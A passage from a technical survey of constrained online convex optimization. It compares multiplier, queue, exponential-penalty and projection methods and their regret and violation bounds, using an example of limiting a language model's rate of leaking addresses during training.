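A milder restriction is possible when the constraints are independent random draws from one distribution. A learner can then compete with every fixed choice that satisfies the constraint in expectation, as Neely and Yu showed in *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (2017). A trainer who measures the leak rate on a fresh random batch of prompts each round is roughly in this position. If attackers pick the prompts to suit the current model, the guarantee covers only comparisons with choices that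 are safe in every round. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, warn that theorems for the adversarial case give a weaker guarantee when applied to random constraints, because a choice that is safe on average can still violate the constraint on some draws.

*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) compares the learner with an intermediate benchmark, choices that stay within budget over every window of K rounds. According to Braverman and colleagues, one setting of this method keeps both regret and violation to at most order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). When K = T, the bound is of order T and therefore useless, as the 2009 result implies it must be.

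### Damped and clipped multipliers

The benchmark problem does not arise when the constraint is fixed, because a fixed choice that satisfies the constraint in total also satisfies it in every round. A learner that knows the constraint could avoid all violation by projection, moving each choice to the nearest permitted point, and still have regret of order √T. But projection can require a lot of computation when the permitted set is complicated. In *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011) asked what a multiplier could achieve instead.

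They first proved that a fixed multiplier fails. For any fixed penalty weight, there are losses and a constraint for which gradient descent has either regret or total violation proportional to T. Their own multiplier follows the additive rule with one change:

λ_{t+1} = max(0, (1 − κη²)·λ_t + η·g(π_t)).

The constant κ damps the multiplier by removing a small fraction of it each round. Without damping, the multiplier could grow so large that the learner's own gradient steps became unstable. With η proportional to 1/√T, the analysis leads to a single inequality, which holds whenever net violation is positive:

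Regret + (net violation)²/(c·√T) ≤ a·√T,

where a and c do not depend on T. Dropping the squared term gives regret of at most a·√T. The bound on violation is weaker because regret can be negative. A learner that breaks the constraint may beat the permitted benchmark by some amount F in every round, so regret can be as low as −FT. The squared net violation is then at most c·√T·(a·√T + FT), which is of order T^(3/2), and net violation is of order T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, with all constants set to 1, that means regret of about 100 and net violation of about 1,000.

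Tightening the constraint by a margin can eliminate net violation. Mahdavi and colleagues impose g + d ≤ 0 with d proportional to T^(−1/4), so the margin adds up to order T^(3/4) over the run, enough to offset the whole bound on violation. The tighter constraint slightly increases the learner's loss in every round, and regret rises to order T^(3/4). The proof also requires the constraint function to be steep enough at the boundary of the tightened set, because if it were nearly flat there, a small tightening could exclude many good choices.

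Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau (2015), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Long-term Constraints*, made the trade-off between regret and violation adjustable. They gave the learner and the multiplier separate step sizes, which shrink roughly like t^(−p) and t^(p−1) for a chosen p between 0 and 1. The resulting bounds are of order T^max(p, 1−p) for regret and T^(1−p/2) for net violation. Setting p = 1/2 reproduces the earlier result, p = 2/3 gives T^(2/3) for both, and p = 3/4 gives T^(3/4) for regret and T^(5/8) for violation. Bringing the violation bound close to √T requires p close to 1, where the regret bound is almost proportional to T. The method can be run without knowing T in advance.

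Yuan and Lamperski matched these bounds for CCV by clipping the constraint, that is, by replacing g with max(0, g). Their multiplier has no memory:

λ_{t+1} = max(0, g(π_{t+1}))/(ση), where σ is a constant.

The multiplier is zero whenever the current choice is safe, and it affects the learner in the same way as a penalty on the squared violation. With η proportional to 1/√T, regret and the sum of squared violations are both of order √T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, CCV is at most the square root of the product of T and the sum of squares, so it is of order T^(3/4). For one smooth constraint and a large enough T, Yuan and Lamperski also bound the violation in each round by order T^(−1/6), provided the violation in the first round is that low. With constants set to 1, this bound is about 0.2 for 10,000 rounds, and halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. In their toy experiment, the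 clipped method followed the constraint boundary closely, while the method of Mahdavi and colleagues oscillated around it.

Strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, improve the bounds to order ln T for regret and √(T·ln T) for CCV. A penalty on drift is strongly convex in the output distribution, but the theorem also assumes bounded slopes, and the penalty's slope grows without limit as probabilities approach zero.

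### The multiplier as a queue

Neely and Yu handled constraints that change every round, and brought net violation down to order √T by assuming a Slater margin. Their multiplier is a virtual queue, a running sum of violations that cannot fall below zero:

Q_{t+1} = max(0, Q_t + g_t(π_t)).

The queue Q_t grows when a round violates the constraint and shrinks when a round satisfies it, with a correction for how far the learner has just moved. The learner minimises V times the loss plus Q_t times the constraint, plus a penalty for moving far from its last choice. The constraint's weight relative to the loss is therefore λ_t = Q_t/V, and the rule is the additive update with step size η = 1/V.

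Since Q_{t+1} is never less than Q_t + g_t(π_t), a queue that starts at zero is always at least as long as net violation so far. A bound on the queue is therefore a bound on net violation. It puts no limit on CCV, as this sequence shows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint value g | −0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Net violation so far | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
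| Queue | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| CCV so far | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

If the pattern continues for 600 rounds, net violation is zero at the end and the queue is 0.8, but CCV is 160.

The Slater margin keeps the queue short. Suppose that some safe choice π₀ has g_t(π₀) ≤ −ξ in every round, that constraint values lie between −L and L, and that the losses of two choices differ by at most F. To keep the algebra brief, let the learner see each round's functions before it chooses, and leave out the charge for moving. Squaring the queue update gives

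Q_{t+1}²/2 − Q_t²/2 ≤ Q_t·g_t(π_t) + L²/2.

The learner's choice minimises V·f_t + Q_t·g_t, so it does at least as well as π₀:

V·f_t(π_t) + Q_t·g_t(π_t) ≤ V·f_t(π₀) − ξ·Q_t.

The two losses differ by at most F, so Q_t·g_t(π_t) ≤ VF − ξ·Q_t, and therefore

Q_{t+1}²/2 − Q_t²/2 ≤ VF + L²/2 − ξ·Q_t.

The right-hand side is negative once Q_t exceeds (VF + L²/2)/ξ, so the queue must then shrink. It can grow by at most L in one round, so it never exceeds (VF + L²/2)/ξ + L. A long queue penalizes violation so heavily that the learner does better by choosing something safe, and each safe round shortens the queue. If the safe choice has half the margin, the queue must be twice as long before the penalty is guaranteed to outweigh the benefit of a lower loss.

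In the real problem, the learner chooses its action using the previous round's functions, and the penalty for moving keeps the resulting errors small. With V = √T, Neely and Yu obtain regret of order √T and net violation of order √T/ξ. Their published violation bound contains a 1/ξ² term, but only because they set a free constant in one lemma for convenience, and the best choice of that constant reduces the term to order 1/ξ. The regret bound does not depend on the margin ξ.

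For a fixed constraint that the learner knows in advance, Yu and Neely's *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations* (2016) keeps regret at order √T and reduces net violation to a constant that does not grow with T. The algorithm multiplies the constraint by T^(1/4) before adding it to a slightly different queue, and multiplies by T^(1/4) again when penalizing the learner. Each unit of violation therefore raises the penalty weight on the constraint by √T instead of 1/√T.

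If the constraints changed between rounds, steps of this size would ruin the regret bound, because the term L²/2 in the derivation above would be of order √T in every round. When the constraint is fixed, the corresponding terms cancel between neighbouring rounds. The scaled queue stays below order T^(1/4)/ξ, and undoing the scaling leaves a net violation of order 1/ξ. Running the algorithm requires knowing how steep the constraint function is, but not the margin. If T is unknown, the algorithm can be restarted with a doubled horizon each time, which raises the violation bound to order ln T. In Yu and Neely's simulation with three linear constraints and 5,000 rounds, this method had the smallest net violation of the four compared, and its regret was similar to that of the two earlier methods with √T guarantees.

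### What a small margin costs

In the address example, the Slater margin ξ equals the tolerance of 0.01, so 1/ξ is 100. With T = 10,000 and every other constant set to 1, the bound √T/ξ is 10,000. Any learner meets that bound, since the violation cannot exceed 1 per round. The T^(3/4) bounds do not depend on the margin and are 1,000 here. √T/ξ becomes smaller than T^(3/4) only after 1/ξ⁴ rounds, or 100 million. Sinha and Vaze, in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, object that big-O notation usually hides the factor 1/ξ, although the margin can be arbitrarily small.

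Better proofs could not remove all of this violation from the bound. The optimal multiplier in the address example could be as high as 50. When T = 10,000, an additive multiplier that starts at zero and rises by 1/√T per unit of violation needs 5,000 units of violation to reach 50. Even if the model leaked an address in every output, that would take more than half the run. Under the multiplicative update at a fixed step size, the violation needed to reach a given multiplier grows only with the logarithm of that multiplier.

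The queue argument also does not extend directly to CCV. A clipped constraint value is never negative, so no choice can satisfy the constraint with a margin, and the queue never shrinks. Yuan and Lamperski reported that they had found no way around this. In 2022, Guo and colleagues removed the need for a Slater margin. Their algorithm, RECOO (short for "rectified online optimization"), adds up only the positive parts of the constraint in its multiplier. With changing constraints, it achieves regret of order √T and CCV of order T^(3/4). With a fixed constraint, its CCV is bounded by a constant, which *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (2024) lists as the best known bound for that case. The drawback, according to Sinha and Vaze, is that the learner must solve a convex optimisation problem in every round.

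Sinha and Vaze list these results in a single CCV column, although several bound only net violation. The table below separates the two measures. Its last column gives each violation bound for T = 10,000 and ξ = 0.01, with all other constants set to 1. The constants differ between papers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

| Result | Constraint | Regret | Violation | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
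| Mahdavi and colleagues | Fixed | √T | T^(3/4) | Net | 1,000 |
| Jenatton and colleagues, p = 2/3 | Fixed | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Net | 464 |
| Yuan and Lamperski, p = 1/2 | Fixed | √T | T^(3/4) | CCV | 1,000 |
| Neely and Yu | Changing | √T | √T/ξ | Net | 10,000 |
| Yu and Neely | Fixed | √T | 1/ξ | Net | 100 |
| Guo and colleagues | Fixed | √T | Constant | CCV | 1 |
| Guo and colleagues | Changing | √T | T^(3/4) | CCV | 1,000 |

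For changing constraints, nobody had yet brought both regret and CCV down to about √T without assuming a margin. Sinha and Vaze later did so, up to a logarithmic factor, using a penalty that grows exponentially with the accumulated violation.

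## 2023 to 2026: exponential penalties bring total violation close to the square root of the number of rounds

The gap closed in two steps. Sinha and Vaze (2023), in *Playing in the Dark*, kept regret at order √T under changing constraints, but their bound on CCV was of order T^(3/4) unless regret was non-negative. A 2024 workshop paper, *Tight Bounds for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, achieved the better bound without that condition, and Sinha and Vaze published the full proof at NeurIPS later that year. Liakopoulos and colleagues had attributed Neely and Yu's √T guarantees to assuming a Slater margin. The new proof doesn't require a margin and is about a page long.

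### The algorithm

In each round t, the learner picks π_t from a convex set of diameter D, then sees a loss f_t and a constraint function g_t, both convex and with slopes of at most G. It must know G, D and the number of rounds T in advance. At least one fixed choice must satisfy the constraint in every round, but it need not satisfy it strictly. If there are several constraints, g_t is their maximum at each point.

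Each round has four steps:

1. Clip and scale the violation: v_t = max(0, g_t(π_t))/(2GD).
2. Add it to the running total: Q_t = Q_{t−1} + v_t, with Q_0 = 0.
3. Set the penalty weight to λ_t = Φ'(Q_t), the slope of Φ(Q) = exp(γQ) − 1 at the new total, with γ = 1/(2√T). This gives λ_t = γ·exp(γQ_t).
4. Take a gradient step on the penalised loss f_t + λ_t·max(0, g_t), and move back to the nearest point of the convex set if the step leaves it.

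AdaGrad, a standard rule for adaptive step sizes, sets the length of the step in the last line. In round t, the learner moves by s_t times D/√(2·Σ|s_τ|²), where s_t is the slope of the penalised loss and the sum runs over all rounds so far. The regret of this rule is at most √2·D·√(Σ|s_τ|²) for any sequence of slopes. This is essential because the penalty weight can make later slopes far larger than early ones.

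The convex set in the last step is the simple one the learner starts with, such as a ball. Each round therefore requires computing two slopes and one easy projection, whereas the algorithm of Guo and colleagues solves a full optimisation problem each round.

### The same algorithm as a multiplicative update

Sinha and Vaze present this as a Lyapunov method. In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a single number that measures how far a system is from where it should be, and a controller keeps the system stable by stopping that number from growing. Their paper does not describe the penalty weight as a multiplier with an update rule of its own. But Lekeufack and Jordan (2024), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, point out that the penalised loss can be seen as a Lagrangian, which makes λ_t its multiplier. The update rule then follows in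 one line:

λ_t = γ·exp(γQ_{t−1} + γv_t) = λ_{t−1}·exp(γv_t).

This is the multiplicative update with the clipped violation in the exponent. AdaGrad's steps do not change if every slope is multiplied by the same constant, so the scaling by 2GD affects only the speed at which λ grows. In the original units, the rule is

λ_t = λ_{t−1}·exp(η·max(0, g_t(π_t))), with η = 1/(4GD√T) and λ_0 = 1/(2√T).

The choice of Φ determines the update rule. With Φ(Q) = Q², the penalty weight would be 2Q_t and rise by 2v_t each round, which is the additive update on clipped violations.

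Clipping turns the multiplicative rule's identity for net violation into one for CCV:

CCV = 4GD√T·ln(λ_T/λ_0).

A bound on the final multiplier therefore gives a bound on CCV. Even a very loose multiplier bound is useful, because the CCV bound depends on the logarithm of the multiplier bound.

### Why regret and violation both stay small

Divide the losses by 2GD too, so that losses and clipped constraints both have slopes of at most 1/(2D), and let Regret_t be the regret on these scaled losses after t rounds. The function Φ is convex, so its rise in one round is at most its slope at the end of the round times the distance covered:

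Φ(Q_t) − Φ(Q_{t−1}) ≤ λ_t·v_t.

Compare the learner with a fixed choice π* that is safe in every round. The choice π* never pays a penalty. In each round, the learner's penalised loss therefore exceeds that of π* by the gap in ordinary loss plus λ_t·v_t, which is at least the gap in ordinary loss plus the rise in Φ. Adding up the rounds gives the regret decomposition:

Φ(Q_t) + Regret_t ≤ Regret'_t,

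where Regret'_t is the regret on the penalised losses. The left side contains both quantities of interest. The right side belongs to an ordinary learning problem without constraints, so AdaGrad's guarantee applies to it. The penalised loss in round τ has a slope of at most (1 + λ_τ)/(2D), and putting this into the guarantee gives

Regret'_t ≤ √t + √(Σ λ_τ²) ≤ √t + λ_t·√t.

The last step replaces every earlier multiplier by the current one, which is valid because the multiplier never falls. Substituting the formulas for Φ and λ_t and rearranging,

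Regret_t ≤ √t + 1 − (1 − γ√t)·exp(γQ_t).

The slope of an exponential function is proportional to its value, so the penalty's contribution to the bound and the rise in Φ are both multiples of exp(γQ_t). If γ ≤ 1/√T, the bracket cannot be negative, and scaled regret is at most √t + 1 however large the violation is.

The same inequality bounds the violation, because regret cannot be arbitrarily negative. Two choices differ in scaled loss by at most 1/2 per round, so Regret_T ≥ −T/2. With γ = 1/(2√T), the bracket is at least 1/2, and therefore

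exp(γQ_T) ≤ 2·(√T + 1 + T/2) ≤ 2(1 + 2T).

Taking logarithms gives Q_T ≤ 2√T·ln(2(1 + 2T)). Multiplying by 2GD restores the original units:

Regret_t ≤ 2GD(√t + 1) for every t ≤ T

CCV_T ≤ 4GD·ln(2(1 + 2T))·√T.

The bound on exp(γQ_T) also limits the multiplier, λ_T = γ·exp(γQ_T), to at most 2√T + 1/√T, even if the trainer sets no ceiling.

The T/2 term, which allows for negative regret, held earlier bounds at T^(3/4). Repeating the argument with Φ(Q) = Q^p and a suitable weight on the loss gives regret of order √T and CCV of order T^(1/2 + 1/(2p)). The additive update has p = 2, which gives T^(3/4). A fourth power gives T^(5/8), and the exponential leaves only a logarithmic factor above √T. If regret is non-negative, the T/2 term disappears and p = 2 already gives √T, which agrees with the condition in the 2023 version.

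The exponential is unnecessary when the losses are strongly convex. Sinha and Vaze use Φ(Q) = Q² in this case, which gives an additive multiplier, and prove regret of order ln T and CCV of order √(T·ln T) under changing constraints.

### The bound in numbers

With G = D = 1, each round adds at most 1 to CCV, so the worst possible average is 1 per round.

| Rounds | Bound on CCV | Average per round | Starting multiplier | Bound on final multiplier |
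|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,200 | 0.42 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 1 million | 61,000 | 0.061 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 790,000 | 0.008 | 0.00005 | 20,000 |

The guarantee permits the worst possible outcome below about 1,100 rounds. At 10,000 rounds it is still weaker than T^(3/4) with a constant of 1, which gives 1,000, and it becomes the stronger bound only after about 30 million rounds. This comparison favors the older results if their true constants exceed 1, but the improvement clearly applies to very long runs.

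G = 1 is also optimistic for a language model. If the learner chooses a distribution over outputs, the leak rate is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that contain an address. The gradient of the leak rate has a 1 for each such output and a 0 for every other, so its Euclidean length is the square root of the number of leaking outputs. A million possible leaking outputs would make G equal to 1,000, and the actual number of such outputs is far larger. Sinha and Vaze note that other learners with adaptive regret bounds can replace AdaGrad in high-dimensional problems, but these constants are still not practical for planning a training run.

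The theorem's step size is also small. At T = 10,000, one unit of violation multiplies λ by exp(1/400), a rise of 0.25%. So whether the multiplicative rule requires less violation than the additive one depends on how high the multiplier must rise. The table below gives the violation required to reach a given level over 100 million rounds. The additive multiplier starts at zero and rises by 1/√T per unit of violation.

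| Multiplier needed | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500,000 | 553,000 |
| 5,000 | 50 million | 737,000 |

For a multiplier of 50, the upper limit in the address example with a Slater margin of 0.01, the multiplicative rule does not reduce violation compared with the additive rule. If the margin is a hundred times smaller and the required multiplier a hundred times higher, violation grows a hundredfold under the additive rule but only by a third under the multiplicative rule. The multiplicative rule therefore protects against large violations when the margin is small or unknown.

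Apart from the logarithm, the rate cannot be improved for both regret and violation at once when the choice has at least T dimensions. In *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sinha and Vaze later achieved much less violation by allowing more regret.

Sinha and Vaze tested the algorithm on credit-card data in which 492 of 284,807 transactions were fraudulent. A small neural network with ten hidden units processed the transactions one at a time and estimated the probability that each was fraudulent. The loss penalised high probabilities on legitimate transactions, and the constraint required a probability of 1 on every fraudulent one. They varied γ to trace the trade-off between missed frauds and false alarms. The area under the resulting curve was about 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

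That is a good score for a network that learns in a single pass from random weights, but it is weak evidence about the constraint. The network's loss is not convex, so the theorem does not cover it, and there was no comparison with another constrained method. Sinha and Vaze argue that the constraint is achievable because networks with more weights than data can fit their data perfectly, but this network has just over 300 weights, and its output function approaches 1 without reaching it.

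### A multiplier that never falls

With clipping, one very safe round can no longer wipe out the multiplier, but the multiplier can rise well above the level the problem requires and stay there. The harm is limited because the penalty λ·max(0, g) is zero wherever the constraint holds. A multiplier that is too high therefore does not push a safe learner further from the boundary. For a fixed loss and constraint, once λ exceeds the optimal multiplier, the best choice under the penalty is the best choice that satisfies the constraint, however large λ becomes.

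The learner slows down instead. AdaGrad divides each step by the accumulated size of past slopes, and a violation at a high multiplier produces a large slope. At λ = 50, one violation can add as much to the sum of squared slopes as 2,600 safe rounds. This shortens all later steps, including those that only reduce the loss.

A more serious problem arises when g_t comes from a random sample. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, the model leaks on exactly 1% of prompts, and the trainer measures the leak rate on batches of 100. About 37% of batches contain no leak, another 37% contain one, and 26% contain two or more. The measured excess averages zero, but the clipped excess averages 0.0037, because the clean batches no longer offset those with two or more leaks. Over 10,000 batches, the clipped excess adds up to 37, which raises the multiplier by only 10% with the theorem's step size of 1/400 (again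 for G = D = 1). With η = 0.5, the same total would multiply it by about 90 million if the model did not react.

A model that does react will leak less and less. At a leak rate of 0.1%, the clipped excess is about 76 times smaller, so the multiplier still rises, but slowly. The trainer asked for a leak rate of 1% and gets a much stricter model, which earns correspondingly less reward.

Sinha and Vaze avoid clipping in a related problem that has constraints but no loss. Their multipliers are additive queues that can decrease, and the algorithm limits the largest total violation over any run of consecutive rounds. If some fixed choice satisfies the constraints on average over every S consecutive rounds, this violation is of order √(ST) or S, whichever is larger, and the learner does not need to know S.

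### Unknown length and predictable rounds

The rate γ = 1/(2√T) requires the trainer to fix the length of the run in advance. It also makes the guarantee weak early on, because the CCV bound is of order √T even after a few rounds. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, replace γ by a rate that shrinks over time:

γ_t = 1/(4·√t·√(ln t + 1)·(ln(ln t + 1) + 1)).

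The logarithms keep the sum of all γ_t² below 1/4, as the proof requires. With 1/√t alone, the sum would grow without limit, roughly as ln t.

A shrinking rate creates a difficulty, since γ_t·Q_t could fall from one round to the next, and the proof relies on an exponent that never does. Sarkar and Sinha therefore enlarge the running total each round by just enough to compensate:

Q_t = (γ_{t−1}/γ_t)·Q_{t−1} + v_t.

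The exponent γ_t·Q_t then rises by γ_t·v_t, and the implied multiplier follows

λ_t = (γ_t/γ_{t−1})·λ_{t−1}·exp(γ_t·v_t).

The multiplier therefore shrinks by the factor γ_t/γ_{t−1} in a safe round, even though the exponent never falls. If every round from 1,000 to 4,000 is safe, the multiplier drops to about 44% of its starting value. This decay follows from Sarkar and Sinha's formulas, though they do not mention it.

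Their regret bound is 2GD(√t + 1) at every round t, the same as before. The CCV bound is of order √t with additional logarithmic factors, which make it much larger. With G = D = 1, it allows an average violation of 1.7 per round over a million rounds, which is too large to be informative. Over a hundred million rounds it allows 0.28 per round, compared with 0.008 for the algorithm that knows T.

The usual alternative, restarting the original algorithm with a doubled horizon, multiplies the original bound by at most about 3.4, so at a million rounds it guarantees an average of at most about 0.21. Restarting has the better theoretical guarantee, but Sarkar and Sinha object that in practice each restart discards what the learner has learned so far. For a language model, this would mean going back to the base model.

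Consecutive rounds are often similar, so Lekeufack and Jordan let the learner predict the next slopes, for instance by reusing the last ones. Their bounds replace T with the sum of squared prediction errors, so both bounds are ten times smaller when predictions are off by 0.1 instead of 1.

They also compute the multiplier from violations up to the previous round, whereas Sinha and Vaze include the current one. This lag adds a term to the proof equal to the sum of v_t·(λ_{t+1} − λ_t). The term is small because the multiplier never falls, so its increases add up to at most its final value.

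Researchers have also applied the regret decomposition to problems with less information. *Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts via Regression* (2026) builds on it for a learner that estimates rewards and costs by regression from past observations.

### Random constraints without a Slater margin

In the batch example, the multiplier needs to be able to fall when a batch is clean. Removing the clipping allows this, but it breaks the proof in two places.

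The benchmark π* now satisfies the constraint only on average. Its penalty can be positive in a given round, but its expected penalty is at most zero because λ_t does not depend on the new draw. Sinha and Vaze's version clips g_t at zero first, and the expected value of max(0, g_t(π*)) can be positive even when the expected value of g_t(π*) is zero.

The proof also fails at AdaGrad's regret term, √(Σ λ_τ²). If the multiplier can fall, this sum can be large even when the current multiplier is small, so the current value of Φ no longer bounds it. Earlier proofs relied on a Slater margin to bring the multiplier down.

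Yu and colleagues cover the cost by subtracting a small amount R_t from every reading:

Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(π_t) − R_t, with λ_t = γ_t·exp(γ_t·Q_t).

Let constraint values lie between −L and L, and let S_t be the sum of λ_τ² up to round t. Then

R_t = 12γ_t·L² + 4DG·(√S_t − √S_{t−1})/λ_t.

Multiplying the last term by λ_t and summing over rounds gives 4DG·√S_T, which is enough to cancel the term that AdaGrad adds. The exponential also keeps the multiplier positive when Q becomes negative, because its slope is always positive. A quadratic Φ would then produce a negative multiplier and reward violations.

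While γ_t changes slowly, this is close to the plain multiplicative update with g − R_t in the exponent. The multiplier rises only if the violation exceeds R_t, so R_t acts as a temporary extra tolerance, the opposite of a tightening margin. When the multiplier is steady and L, D and G are all 1, R_t is about 3/√t. In the address example, R_t would be 0.03 at round 10,000, which is three times the actual tolerance, and would fall to 0.003 by round one million.

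The extra tolerance adds to the violation, since net violation equals Q_{T+1} plus the sum of all R_t. Yu and colleagues prove that both parts are small enough to keep expected net violation on the order of √T·ln T. They also prove that expected regret is of order √T against every fixed choice that satisfies the constraint on average. The learner does not need to know T.

They also prove bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ, in which violation grows with ln(T/δ). Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, obtain such a guarantee under a Slater margin ξ, but their violation bound contains a term √T/(ξδ). Ignoring constants, this term multiplies √T by 2,000 when ξ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, while ln(T/δ) is about 12 at T = 10,000. The factor 1/δ appears because Zhang and colleagues use Markov's inequality to turn a bound on the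 average into one that holds with high probability.

For random constraints, Yu and colleagues bound only net violation. A learner that matches such a benchmark cannot have a comparable bound on CCV, because in the example above a model exactly at its tolerance already accumulates 0.0037 of CCV per batch. When an adversary chooses the constraints and the benchmark is safe in every round, a clipped version of their algorithm achieves regret of order √T and CCV of order √T·ln T.

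### Noisy readings of the constraint

Yu and colleagues assume that every draw of the constraint comes from the same distribution. Aggarwal lets an adversary change the constraints from round to round, and the learner can read them only with random error. If the true value is zero and the error is normal with standard deviation σ, a clipped reading averages about 0.4σ, so clipping again turns noise into apparent violation.

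His algorithm, LEDGER, adds up signed readings and resets the balance to zero whenever it would become negative:

Q_t = max(0, Q_{t−1} + reading − r_t), with λ_t = α·(exp(α·Q_{t−1}) − 1).

Here α is of order √(ln T/T), and r_t has the same purpose as R_t above. The multiplier is zero when the balance is zero, so safe rounds can switch off the penalty completely. The multiplicative rule applies to λ + α rather than to λ itself, so this multiplier can start from zero. LEDGER also cuts off readings beyond ±1/α so that one large error cannot inflate the multiplier. It sets λ_t before the round's reading arrives, so errors in the reading do not distort the weight on that round's slope.

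Expected regret is of order √T. The largest overspend over any run of consecutive rounds is of order √(T·ln T), and Aggarwal shows that no learner with regret of order √T can remove the logarithm. With slopes and diameter of 1 and σ = 0.1, the bound on overspend is about 0.11 per round over a million rounds.

For CCV, however, Aggarwal describes two worlds in which a learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. In world A, the limit is always x ≤ 1/2, but a coin flip shifts each reading by +θ or −θ. In world B, the readings are exact, but the limit jumps between 1/2 − θ and 1/2 + θ. The learner sees the same readings in both. If it stays well below 1/2, it loses reward in world A, and if it goes above 1/2 − θ, it violates the constraint in half the rounds of world B. So either regret in A or CCV in B must be at least θT/3.

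A trainer faces the same ambiguity when a batch has a leak rate of 2% against a tolerance of 1%. The model's true leak rate may be 1% and the excess due to chance, or the prompts in that batch may really be harder. Knowing the distribution of the errors helps only a little. Aggarwal proves that no learner can keep both regret and CCV at order T^0.99, even when the errors are normal with a known σ.

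## Projection instead of penalties, and whether the square-root bound can be beaten

A learner can respect constraints without putting a price on violations. It can take an ordinary gradient step on the loss, then move to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint seen so far. Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, analyse this method for constraints that change every round. Let S_t be the set of choices that satisfy the constraints of rounds 1 to t, and s_t the slope of the loss at π_t. The next choice is

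π_{t+1} = the point of S_t nearest to π_t − η_t·s_t, with η_t = D/(G√t).

As before, D is the diameter of the learner's convex set and G is the largest slope of any loss or constraint.

A fixed choice π* that is safe in every round belongs to every S_t. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, so projecting onto S_t never moves the current choice farther from π*. The usual analysis of gradient descent then bounds regret by 1.5·GD√T, the same bound as without constraints.

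Violation depends on how far the projections move the learner. The choice π_t satisfies the constraints up to round t − 1 but may violate g_t. The nearest point of S_t satisfies g_t, and the slope of g_t is at most G, so the violation is at most G times the distance to that point. In one dimension, S_t is an interval, and each violation shortens it by at least the distance the learner must move. These distances sum to at most D, so CCV never exceeds GD, regardless of the number of rounds.

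The exponential penalty does much worse on such easy problems. Suppose a learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, incurs a loss of x, and must keep x at 1/2 or above. If it starts at 0, projection violates the constraint once, by 1/2, and then stays at 1/2. Under the algorithm of Sinha and Vaze with T = 10,000, the multiplier starts at 0.005, and the learner stays at 0 until the multiplier exceeds 1. By the identity between CCV and the multiplier, this takes 4√T·ln 200, or about 2,100 units of violation, spread over more than 4,200 rounds. Vaze and Sinha prove that the algorithm's CCV can be of order √T·ln T even in one dimension with the same loss and constraint in every round. A better proof therefore can't remove the logarithm from the algorithm's upper bound, but the logarithm is due to the algorithm rather than the problem.

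### What a projection costs

Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to avoid the computation needed for projection, which depends on the shape of the set. There is a simple formula for the nearest point of a ball or a box, but for most other sets, finding that point is itself an optimisation problem. In *Projection-free Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sarkar, Chakrabartty and colleagues regard projection as the main computational burden and look for algorithms that don't use it.

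When the constraints change, projecting onto S_t takes more work as the run goes on, because S_t combines up to t constraints and the learner has to store them all. The learner must also know each constraint's whole function, or at least the set of choices that satisfy it, whereas the exponential penalty needs only the constraint's value and slope at the learner's current choice. A table in Vaze and Sinha's paper lists the computation per round for both algorithms as "projection", defined as projection onto the original convex set. This understates the computation their own method needs, because it projects onto S_t.

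For a fixed constraint, *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) gives a method that needs less computation. It follows each gradient step on the loss with one gradient step on the constraint, called a Polyak step. If the constraint has value g and slope s, the Polyak step has length g/|s| and ends where the constraint's linear approximation reaches zero. This equals a penalty step with step size η and weight max(0, g)/(η|s|²), so the weight resembles the memoryless multiplier of Yuan and Lamperski. The method satisfies the constraint in every round and keeps regret at order √T, using only the constraint's value and slope at the learner's choices.

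### How much violation no learner can avoid

Sinha and Vaze prove a √T lower bound on both regret and CCV in T or more dimensions. The proof uses a box with T coordinates, each between 0 and 1/√T, so its diameter is 1. Round t involves only coordinate t. A coin flip determines whether this coordinate must be at most 1/(4√T) or at least 3/(4√T), and the loss is its distance from the threshold that applies. The learner must choose before the flip, so its expected violation and expected loss are both at least 1/(4√T), half the gap between the thresholds. Over T rounds, each expected total is at least √T/4, while the fixed point that sets every coordinate to the threshold that applies has no loss and no violation.

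With only d coordinates, the surprises end after d rounds and both totals are about √d/4. Half the coordinates can be used for this example and the other half for a standard hard problem without constraints. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) uses this split to show that regret of order √T and CCV of order √d can be unavoidable together. In two dimensions, the lower bound on CCV is only a constant, far below √T.

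A language model has billions of weights, usually far more than its training has rounds, so the high-dimensional case applies. But the example also needs a constraint that introduces something new in every round, which a limit on the leak rate over one fixed distribution of prompts does not do.

Projection reaches the lower bound, up to a constant factor, when every S_t is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Each coordinate then behaves like the one-dimensional problem, so the projection distances add up to at most the sum of the box's side lengths, and CCV is at most √d·GD. The lower bound applies here because the coin-flip example consists of such boxes. Vaze and Sinha also prove a bound that does not grow with T when every S_t is a ball.

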